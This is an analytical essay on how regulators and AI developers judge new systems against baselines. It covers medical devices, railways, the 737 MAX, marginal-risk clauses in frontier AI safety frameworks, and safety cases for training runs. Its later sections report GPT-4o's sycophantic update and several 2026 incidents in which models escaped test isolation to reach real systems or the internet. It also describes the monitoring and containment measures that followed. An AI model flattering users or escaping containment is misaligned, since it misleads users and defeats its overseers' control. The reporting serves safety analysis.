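Many predicates go back through a chain of earlier comparisons to devices that were on sale before the law took effect on 28 May 1976. Congress let those devices stay on sale, and the FDA never systematically reviewed most of them for safety. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, concluded that the 510(k) process generally didn't assess safety and effectiveness, because it mostly compared devices with others that nobody had assessed. Showing that a device is equivalent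 to an old one is weak evidence that it is safe if nobody knows how often the old one fails. The same is true of statistics showing that a new system is "not worse" than the existing one.

### Metal-on-metal hips

The FDA cleared the ASR XL, a hip implant made by the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy, through 510(k) without a clinical trial. The implant's metal ball rubbed against its metal cup, shedding particles that could damage the tissue around the joint. DePuy recalled the ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons worldwide had implanted about 93,000 of them. In data from the joint registry for England and Wales, about 13% of patients with the ASR XL had needed another operation within five years, while the British benchmark at the time was no more than 10% within ten years.

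*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the ASR XL's chain of predicates back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The chain included early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had given up because too many failed. A device that its manufacturer withdrew voluntarily can still serve as a predicate, but one that the FDA removed from the market can't.

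A long chain of predicates can also hide a gradual decline. If each of 30 devices were 2% more likely to fail than its predicate, the last would be 81% more likely to fail than the first. No ordinary trial would detect a 2% difference, so each device could appear equivalent to its predicate. Comparing each new device with the first one, or with a fixed limit, would be more likely to reveal the decline. The British registry helped because it counted failures for both old and new hips, and its benchmark stayed the same when a worse hip came onto the market.

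The FDA ended the special treatment of metal-on-metal total hips, an old device category, only after the failures. In 2016 it began to require manufacturers to apply for full premarket approval, with evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

### Devices with no predecessor

The same 1976 law put devices with no predicate in class III by default, the class for the highest risks, alongside devices such as artificial heart valves. A simple new device for holding a tube in place could have ended up there because nobody had sold anything like it before. The law thus treated novelty as if it were high risk, while a dangerous device could avoid the same scrutiny if it resembled an old one.

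Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 to correct this. It lets a manufacturer ask the FDA to put a new kind of device in class I or II if general rules, or special rules for that kind of device, can give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. At first, manufacturers had to apply through 510(k) and be turned down before using the route, but since 2012 they have been able to apply directly.

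In 2018 the FDA used De Novo to authorise IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a specialist interpreting them. The FDA based its decision on evidence of how the software worked in its intended use. The company had tested it on 900 patients in primary care clinics, and it correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. Later manufacturers can name IDx-DR as a predicate, which gives them a better starting point than a device from before 1976, though a long chain of small changes could still produce a device very different from the one the FDA reviewed.

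### Novelty as one criterion among several

European railway law does not assume that a change is dangerous because it is new. Under EU Regulation 402/2013, the company proposing a change first asks whether it affects safety at all. If it does, the company uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant, on six criteria:

- **Failure consequence.** What is the worst credible result if the changed system fails, taking account of safeguards outside it?
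- **Novelty.** Is the change new to the railway industry, or new to the company making it?
- **Complexity.** How complicated is the change?
- **Monitoring.** Could staff watch the changed system throughout its life and step in when needed?
- **Reversibility.** Could they go back to the old system?
- **Additionality.** What does the change amount to when combined with other recent changes that the company judged not to be significant?

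The test can catch a familiar technology that a particular railway has never used, as the offshore industry's novelty grids can. The last criterion also helps guard against the kind of drift that 510(k) allows, because a company can't avoid scrutiny by splitting a large change into ten small ones, as long as someone adds them up.

If the change is significant, the company has to identify the hazards and show that it has controlled each one. It can do this by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the change with a reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent body then assesses the work. If the change isn't significant, the company only has to document why.

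Under the regulation, an old system can serve as a reference only if its safety has proved acceptable in use and it would still qualify for approval in the country where the company will make the change. It must also have similar functions and work under similar conditions. Ariane 4 would have failed this last requirement as a reference for Ariane 5's alignment software. The early metal hips would have been poor references because of their failures in use.

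But these checks apply only to an old system that someone wants to use as a reference. If a company rejects a proposed signalling system and keeps its old one, the significance test doesn't require it to check whether the old one would still qualify for approval. The company also decides for itself whether a change is significant, and it saves time and money by deciding that it isn't.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

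Boeing had similar reasons to present part of a new aircraft as a small change. It had the 737 MAX certified as an amended version of the 737, a design first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

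The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX quoted minutes from a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and more pilot training. Boeing then treated MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, a system the 737 already had. Airlines wanted to avoid simulator training for pilots who could already fly the 737, and Boeing had promised one airline a discount on each aircraft if that training became necessary.

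Boeing later increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from about 0.6 degrees to about 2.5 degrees. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on training. The group didn't know the full range of conditions in which MCAS could now operate, and it removed MCAS from its report. Pilots' manuals didn't explain the system either.

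MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading made it repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air plane, and 189 people died. The same happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide. It returned to service in the US in late 2020, with changes that included making MCAS compare both sensors.

Reviewers applying the six railway criteria would have had several reasons to examine MCAS. The worst credible failure was a crash. The function was new to the 737, and Boeing made it more powerful after the first assessment, the kind of step the additionality criterion is meant to catch. But the criteria depend on honest answers. If reviewers had relied on what the employees who wanted to avoid training told them, they might have found the change insignificant.

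Regulators have good reasons to let manufacturers amend an old design. A pilot who knows one 737 can use much of that knowledge in the next, and certifying every part again would take effort away from the parts that have changed. The older 737s also had a good safety record, but they didn't have MCAS, so that record couldn't include its failures. Amending the old design also let Boeing keep some features on the 737 MAX that a new aircraft could not have had, such as a crew-alerting system that didn't meet the latest rules. Treating the MAX as a derivative therefore reduced scrutiny of a new component and of some old ones.

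### Analysing what happens if nothing is done

The US National Environmental Policy Act covers the existing situation more directly. When a federal agency proposes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as approving a railway, it must write a statement of the likely effects and study a reasonable range of alternatives. These must be technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose of the proposal. Since 2023 the Act has required the agency, when it considers the alternative of taking no action, to analyze "any negative environmental impacts of not implementing the proposed agency action".

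This duty previously came from regulations by the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, which required agencies to include "the alternative of no action". The council withdrew those regulations in 2025, but the duty in the Act remains. In 1981 the council explained that, for a programme already running, no action means continuing on the present course. For a new project, it means that the project doesn't go ahead, and the agency should also consider what others would predictably do instead. For example, if refusing a railway to a factory would lead to a new road and more lorries, the analysis should include them.

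For the laboratory, this would mean describing another year of method A, including the models it will train and the harmful steps that raters may miss. It would also mean asking what researchers would do if the reviewers rejected B. The researchers might still use B informally on internal models, where nobody would record the results.

The present wording requires an agency to report the negative effects of not acting but doesn't mention the positive ones, so a hurried agency could make inaction look worse than it is. But the agency also has to report the effects of the proposal, which should reveal much of the harm that inaction would avoid.

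The Act does not dictate what the agency then chooses. The Supreme Court said in 1989 that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so an agency can describe the dangers of its present course in detail and still stay on it. The Act also does not normally require a statement for something that is already running unless someone proposes a new federal action.

### Which rules reveal the old system's risk?

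The rules can be compared by when they require someone to review the existing system and by what can happen to that system as a result.

| Rule | When someone must examine the existing system | What can happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| US chemicals law of 1976 | When the EPA wanted to restrict it | Restrictions, if the EPA could prove its case |
| The 2016 reform | In turn, starting with high-priority chemicals | Restrictions or a ban |
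| Article 111, private users | After a significant change in design | It has to meet the current rules |
| Article 111, public authorities | By August 2030 | It has to meet the current rules |
| GAMAB | When engineers compare a new system with it | Nothing under this rule |
| 510(k) | When a manufacturer names it as a predicate, though its risk may remain unmeasured | Nothing under this rule |
| Regulation 402/2013 | When a company uses it as a reference | It may no longer qualify as a reference |
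| National Environmental Policy Act | When an agency studies a proposal | Nothing, unless the agency chooses to act |

The no-action analysis is the best of these for a review already under way, because it includes the existing system among the options and assesses the harm it will do. GAMAB comes close, but it uses the existing system only as a standard for comparison. The 510(k) route is weaker, because a device can pass by resembling one whose risk nobody has measured. A significance test helps reviewers decide how much work a change deserves, but it doesn't examine the existing system in a comparable way.

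None of these four would have made the laboratory examine A in a year when nobody proposed B. Only the 2016 chemicals reform and the deadline for public authorities require a review without a proposal, and both depend on enough staff to do the reviews. The EPA evaluates 20 chemicals at a time, which is slow for an inventory of tens of thousands. A laboratory has far fewer training methods in use, so it could review each one every year or two.

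## What do AI developers compare a new model with?

GAMAB, the French railway rule, requires engineers to compare a new system with an existing one that does the same job, but AI developers choose their own comparison. They increasingly report marginal risk, which is the new model's risk minus the risk of some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list four baselines in use: human performance, an earlier state of the world (such as the technology of 2023), the developer's previous model, and a competitor's model. OpenAI used its previous model as a baseline when it judged GPT-6.1 Astra.

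### One model, four verdicts

Suppose a developer wants to know how dangerous a new model would be in the hands of a hacker. The developer sets up 100 practice computer networks, and the model breaks into 30 of them. Suppose also that the developer's rule allows a new model to break into at most five more networks than the baseline.

| Baseline | Networks broken into | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
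| Professional human testers | 45 | 15 fewer | Pass |
| The best technology of early 2023 | 3 | 27 more | Fail |
| The developer's previous model | 27 | 3 more | Pass |
| A competitor's best model | 34 | 4 fewer | Pass |

The model fails only when compared with the world as it was in 2023. A developer that can choose its baseline after seeing the scores can therefore nearly always find one that the model passes.

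The comparison with human testers is lenient, because the model could score lower than a professional and still add more risk. A professional who can break into 45 networks charges for her time, works on one network at a time and may turn down a criminal's offer. An attacker with access to the model could run thousands of copies overnight.

Whether a model passes can also depend on whether the increase is measured as a number or a percentage. Three more networks than the previous model's 27 is within the limit of five, but it is an 11% increase, so the model would fail a rule that allowed only 10%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

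The right baseline depends on what the developer is deciding. If it is deciding whether to release the model, it should ask what would happen if it held the model back. Attackers would go on using the previous model and the competitor's, so the new one may add little risk. If the developer is deciding whether its models have become too dangerous altogether, that comparison is useless, because it treats the previous model's 27 networks as normal. The developer then needs the 2023 baseline or an absolute limit, and it may find that it should withdraw the previous model too.

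### When the baseline moves

If a developer always compares a new model with its previous one, risk can build up without any model failing a review, as it could along the chain of hip implants. Suppose the first model has a 1% yearly chance of causing a serious incident, and each later release may carry up to 10% more risk than the one before. After ten more releases that each use the full allowance, the chance is 1% × 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6%. The table shows the results of three possible tests at various points in the series.

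| Release | Yearly chance of an incident | At most 10% above its predecessor | At most 10% above the first model | Below a limit of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2nd | 1.21% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 4th | 1.46% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 5th | 1.61% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 10th | 2.59% | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A moving baseline can also push risk down. If each release had to be 10% safer than the last, the tenth would have about 35% of the original risk. Risk can build up when developers allow a small increase each time or can't detect one. If the first model gave harmful answers to 0.1% of requests, testers would need about 1.3 million requests for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase in that rate. A developer could therefore follow a rule of "no measurable increase" and still reach the figures in the table.

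The increase can happen faster when developers compare their models with one another's. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two baselines. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by assuming people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the choice of baseline was inconsistent. They worry that under post-AI baselines each model may look acceptable while the combined risk of AI development becomes unacceptable.

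Suppose five developers take turns releasing models, each 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market. After two rounds, risk has risen by a factor of 2.6, though each developer has released only two models. Each could truthfully report that its latest model was only 10% riskier than one already on the market.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of the same danger, describing a "slippery slope" on which people come to accept progressively more dangerous models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call it a "boiling frog" effect and report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, has warned of "risk creep". These are arguments about what could happen, not measurements of how much total risk has grown because of developers' choice of baselines.

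### Why measure marginal risk at all?

Developers could avoid the problem by no longer using marginal risk, but they would then be unable to separate the harm a model adds from the harm that would happen anyway. Criminals broke into networks before language models existed. If a region would suffer 100 serious attacks a year without a new model and 103 with it, the developer can prevent only the three extra attacks by holding the model back. Counting all 103 against the model would make every release look very dangerous and would not help the developer choose between releases.

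Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk. Williams and colleagues explain that catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little evidence about how likely they are. Testers can still compare two models on the same tasks without knowing how often either would cause a catastrophe.

For some risks, analysts can estimate the baseline from history. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure that starts by estimating the risk when nobody uses language models. Analysts break a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into steps and estimate each step from past frequencies, case studies and incident reports. At least one specialist in the field reviews the scenario. The analysts then estimate how much language models change each step.

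The procedure works differently for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. This can't happen without an AI system, so there is no baseline for it, and all of the risk counts as added risk when a model is compared with a world without AI. A developer should therefore be especially wary of using its previous model as the baseline for loss of control, because that comparison leaves out most of the risk.

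### Competitors as the baseline

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks for managing severe risks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them, explicitly or implicitly, considered risk relative to competitors' models. A company that does this might weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker ones.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the most detailed conditions. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a system with "High or Critical capability" and no comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer",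 and share information to support that claim.

Anthropic made a similar exception in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it replaced in February 2026. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to reduce it. The first version of the policy, in 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and only in consultation with governmental authorities.

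In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a sentence that had made its adoption of safety protocols partly dependent on other organisations, but it still allowed itself to adjust a model's security if publicly available models had similar capabilities and weaker security. Meta set its critical threshold at models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Microsoft and Amazon compared a model's usefulness to an attacker with that of tools already available. Microsoft explicitly counted other companies' open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, among those tools.

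These clauses have a sensible purpose. If a terrorist can already get the same help from another model, strict safeguards on this one may cost a great deal and protect nobody. Safeguards can also put a careful company at a disadvantage against a careless one. Biologists sometimes reason similarly about a virus that several laboratories already hold, though under much stricter regulation. But Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has killed more people.

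To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish that the other model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Both are difficult to judge from outside. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025, before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold for them. It would have known even less about a competitor's model, and competitors may keep their safeguards secret.

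The company then has to show that weakening its own safeguards won't add much risk. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues say this requires that attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold. An attacker may use the best-known model because he has never heard of the more dangerous one.

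Accidents are a clearer case, because the harm depends on how many people use a model with weak safeguards. Suppose two companies each have 50 million users, and that serious harm befalls one user in a million each year with weak safeguards and one in ten million with strong ones. If only the competitor's safeguards are weak, 55 people are seriously harmed each year. If the second company weakens its own to match, the number rises to 100.

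OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer may still allow it to weaken its safeguards a lot. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests and a competitor's stop 90%, OpenAI could drop to 91% and keep the promise, but nine times as many harmful requests would get through. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

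The comparison is most lenient when the rest of the industry is most dangerous. In the forum thread *marginal risk is bs*, one participant reasons that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reply gives the example of three developers with an independent 80% probability each. If that is the chance that each causes a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 99.2%. Removing one developer leaves 96%, so its marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. If the other two had a chance of only 1% each, the same developer, still at 80%, would add 78 points.

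*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the related worry that if developers also compare a new model with those they expect competitors to release, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Courts have faced similar reasoning. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can argue that he would have fallen ill without its asbestos, but some jurisdictions hold every mine liable anyway. Meta's test of whether a scenario would occur "without this particular model" has the same gap, because if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is unique.

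The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let developers compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to secure them, according to Williams and colleagues. This makes some sense, since guarding a model's weights against theft achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable model. It is less clear whether the code allows the same comparison when developers decide on safeguards against harmful behaviour.

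### A fixed baseline and an absolute limit

The simplest remedy for a moving baseline is to use a fixed one. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes developers as choosing between marginal risk and static historical standards set at a specific time. A developer can use both by comparing each new model with its predecessor, to see what the latest changes did, and with the first model in the series.

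The older baseline also makes increases easier to detect. Detecting a 10% rise from a harmful-answer rate of 0.1% takes about 1.3 million requests per model, while detecting a 50% rise takes about 62,000. Testers who compare a new model with the first in the series can therefore detect the combined effect of increases that were each too small to detect between one release and the next. A developer that wants to allow a 50% rise over ten releases could also limit each release to a rise of about 4%.

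But a fixed baseline gets out of date. By 2026, network owners may have fixed the weaknesses that made their systems easy to attack in 2023, perhaps with the help of AI. A model that looks alarming compared with 2023 technology might then do less damage than the comparison suggests. Testers also have to measure the baseline again whenever the tests change, which is easy for a model the developer has kept but harder for the state of the world in an earlier year. If the first model was already too dangerous, a similar result for a new model doesn't show that the new one is safe.

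An absolute limit deals with that last problem. In the ten-release example, a limit of 1.5% would have stopped the fifth release, whatever its predecessor's risk was. But applying the limit requires an estimate of absolute risk, which marginal risk was supposed to make unnecessary. The fifth release would have passed if its risk had been estimated only 7% too low.

The European code allows for such errors by requiring a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin should cover capability gains after the assessment, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. They find that developers often leave the margin out. If the developer in the example thought its estimates could be 20% too low, it could stop at an estimated 1.2% instead of 1.5%. The second release, at 1.21%, would then have narrowly failed if the estimates were accurate.

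Alaga and Chen ask developers to state which baseline they use, to be more open about the factors behind the risk, and to prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. These requests are less demanding than a numerical limit. Stating the baseline takes almost no effort and would let outsiders recognise the five-developer pattern. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* is more specific about the baseline. It recommends comparing a model with standard tools such as internet search, and advises against using every available model as a baseline, since people have already spread models that lack sufficient safeguards.

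### Models that can't be recalled

The choice of baseline matters more when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it can't correct a mistake by withdrawing the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was written on behalf of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It compares an open-weight model with existing tools and with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. It treats the added risk as minimal if the open model only offers what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

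The comparison determines how much checking the model gets. A model more capable than the best closed ones needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring. A model about as capable as the best closed ones gets standardised tests. One well below them needs only lighter measures.

This baseline also moves. Suppose the best closed model can break into 34 of the practice networks and an open model can break into 30. The open model is close enough to the frontier to get the standardised tests. If the best closed model can break into 80 a year later, another open model that manages 30 would count as well below the frontier and get a lighter check, though it would be just as useful to an attacker. The lighter check could be reasonable if defences had improved in the meantime, but comparing the models doesn't show whether they have.

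Tse and colleagues propose several ways to reduce this problem. They want developers to suspend a release whenever a model crosses certain "red lines", whatever other models can do. They warn that small increases over successive releases can compound, and want developers to review the release threshold periodically. They also want developers to retest a model after a material change, such as new training data or new tools.

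They also insist that testers measure what a well-resourced attacker could do with an open model's weights, not how the model behaves on the day of release. A closed model's safeguards stay in place because the developer runs it, but anyone who has downloaded an open model can remove them by further training. If the open model in the example could break into 30 networks as released but 50 after an attacker had retrained it, testers should compare the 50 with the closed model's 34.

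Tse and colleagues note that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with closed ones. A developer may therefore claim that a model adds little risk when nobody has made the comparison.

### Comparing without knowing the right answer

Testers in the earlier examples could tell whether a model had broken into a network, but in many jobs that AI systems take over, nobody knows the right answer, and nobody ever checked how often the old system got it wrong. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for this situation. They note that the necessary data may be missing because outcomes are late or never known, or because the data are too expensive to collect. They say this is especially common for old systems that people consider safe "by convention".

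In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to government purchasing. Normally, two people score each supplier's bid independently and settle disagreements by discussion or by asking a third person. In a pilot, the AI model GPT-4o replaced one of the two. It received the bid and the scoring rules but no training on past decisions, because such training would have made it agree with human reviewers for the wrong reason.

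The claim in the safety case is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. To support this claim, Lee and colleagues recommend testing whether the system gives stable answers when someone rewords a question, how well it performs on controlled tasks, and how well it performs when people or other AI systems try to expose its faults. Testers then combine the results and check whether the new system is worse than the old by more than an agreed margin. The safety case must also include reasons why the old process is a suitable comparator.

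The researchers compared pairs of human reviewers with pairs of one human and the AI on 200 synthetic cases. The difference in inconsistency between the two kinds of pair was −0.2%, or practically zero. This is useful evidence that replacing one reviewer with the AI would not greatly increase disagreements, but much weaker evidence that the decisions would be as good.

Suppose each tender either meets a requirement or doesn't, and each human reviewer misjudges 10% of tenders, independently of the other. Suppose also that the AI misjudges 28%, including every tender that its human partner misjudges.

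| Pair | Both right | Disagree | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| A human and the AI | 72% | 18% | 10% |

The two kinds of pair disagree equally often, so the gap is zero. But reviewers discuss a tender only when they disagree, and the share of mistakes that nobody discusses has risen from 1% to 10%. Complete overlap is an extreme assumption, though some overlap is likely if a well-written but misleading tender can fool both people and models.

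Agreement can also mislead in the other direction. If the AI's partner is wrong on 10% of tenders, an AI that was never wrong would disagree with it on 10% of them, and so would an AI that made all of the partner's mistakes and an equal number of its own. The office can't tell from the disagreements which of these AIs it has bought unless it knows some of the right answers.

The number of cases is also small for a claim of "no worse". If pairs of reviewers disagree on about 18% of tenders, and each kind of pair scores a different set of 200, chance alone could shift the gap between their disagreement rates by about 7.5 percentage points either way. The office would need about 4,600 tenders for each kind of pair to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase in disagreement of more than two points. It could use fewer if both kinds of pair scored the same tenders.

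Synthetic tenders offer a way to look for shared mistakes, which more cases would not reveal. Whoever writes the tenders can plant known faults, such as a price that leaves out a required service, and count how often each kind of pair misses them. The office would also learn how often its two human reviewers miss the same fault, which it may never have measured despite relying on them for years.

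## How are changes to AI training and testing methods reviewed?

OpenAI repeatedly changed how it trained GPT-4o, the model that replaced one of the two tender reviewers in that pilot, without changing the model's name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to the version in ChatGPT in about a year. Staff often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into an update. Someone who had checked ChatGPT's answers one month could therefore be relying on a differently trained model the next.

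### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update changed the model's reinforcement learning. In this training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI gives each one a weight. Staff had developed changes to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

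OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The company called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

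Changes that are harmless on their own could cause harm together. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the main signal has 70 of 100 points of weight, and the model becomes sycophantic if that share falls below 60%. Three changes each add ten points of weight to other signals. Each change passes when tested alone, because the main signal still has 70 of 110 points, or 64%. Its share falls below 60% when the changes are combined, to 58% with any two and 54% with all three.

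Testing the combined model could have caught this, and OpenAI did test it. The results generally looked good, both on fixed sets of questions and in a trial with a small number of users. Some in-house experts who talked to the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

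The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by how often users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update had trained the model partly on those same ratings. A good score would show that the training had worked, but not that rewarding what users liked was a good idea. A more independent trial might have measured how often the model agreed with false statements.

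OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the experts' doubts alone. It released the update because trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It then changed its rules so that behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, can block a release even if staff can't measure the problem precisely and the user trial looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process.

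The new rule gives more weight to experts' impressions, which could favour the old version. People who have used one version for months will notice any change in its tone, but may no longer notice its faults. A laboratory could reduce this problem by having experts compare answers from both versions without knowing which is new.

### Going back was also a choice

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. That night they changed its system prompt, the instructions it gets before a conversation, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began returning users to the earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a mistake in the rollback could also have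 affected many people.

By Monday, OpenAI was choosing between the old version of GPT-4o and the updated one with better instructions, which it could have kept while it worked on a further fix. Going back meant losing any real improvements in the update, such as fresher data. It also meant relying on a model that the release process had not tested for sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while before the update.

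OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the earlier version's behaviour as more balanced, but neither of the company's accounts measures how sycophantic that version was. Returning to it was still easy to defend, because the update was visibly causing harm, nobody had had time to study the patched version, and staff had much more experience with the old one. But the old version was only the best available option, and OpenAI still had to find out how good it was.

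### Isolation that nobody had proven for stronger models

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during an established type of test. To find out how much damage a model could do in a cyberattack, developers and outside testers let it attack practice targets with some of its safeguards switched off, and rely on isolation to keep it away from real systems. The models reached real systems because someone had misconfigured an outside tester's environment.

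Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. According to Anthropic's account, cited in a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

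Years of uneventful tests with weaker models would have been poor evidence that this one layer was enough. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 tests and staff accidentally leave a connection open in ten of them. A weak model that misuses an open connection 1% of the time has a 90% chance of causing no incident, while a stronger model that does so half the time will almost certainly cause at least one. The staff make the same mistakes in both cases, but the weak model's limitations usually hide them, much as the Therac-20's interlocks hid its software error.

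Anthropic's pre-release tests didn't reveal the problem either. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that these tests had given no warning of such severe misalignment, and that it had since added tests aimed directly at the behaviour. It also said the most worrying behaviour remained hard to identify before release.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It then added monitoring that can stop a test in progress, moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation, and asked outside testers to check the isolation before each test. Pausing was safer than carrying on with tests that might reach real systems, but it also meant going without tests that developers use to find out how dangerous a model is. A long pause would be risky if the company kept releasing models in the meantime.

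OpenAI also had to review work already under way after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It assessed each piece of work before allowing it to resume, so staff couldn't justify continuing just because the work had been running for months. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller ones to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards, which is a form of staged trial.

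These reviews were expensive and incomplete. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its test environments, fixed previously unknown flaws that they found, and resumed training on 1 October. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had found other weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

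A safeguard can also be missing without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's automatic filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not cover these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A filter that isn't running produces no alarms, so its log looks the same as if there were nothing to block. A laboratory could find such a gap within a day by sending a harmless test message daily that the filter should catch.

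### Safety cases for training runs

After these incidents, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, with the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

Buhl and colleagues had already defined safety cases in 2024 to include decisions about developing a system as well as releasing it. But Feakins and colleagues found that most work on AI safety cases concentrated on release and included little about earlier decisions. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout development, not merely because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. Testing only the finished model would miss, for example, an early training decision that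 made its reasoning harder to monitor.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure that OpenAI proposed and had begun to put in place:

1. The training team writes the safety case. It covers how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how staff monitor it.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
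3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.
4. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company immediately activates a plan to pause all affected runs. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

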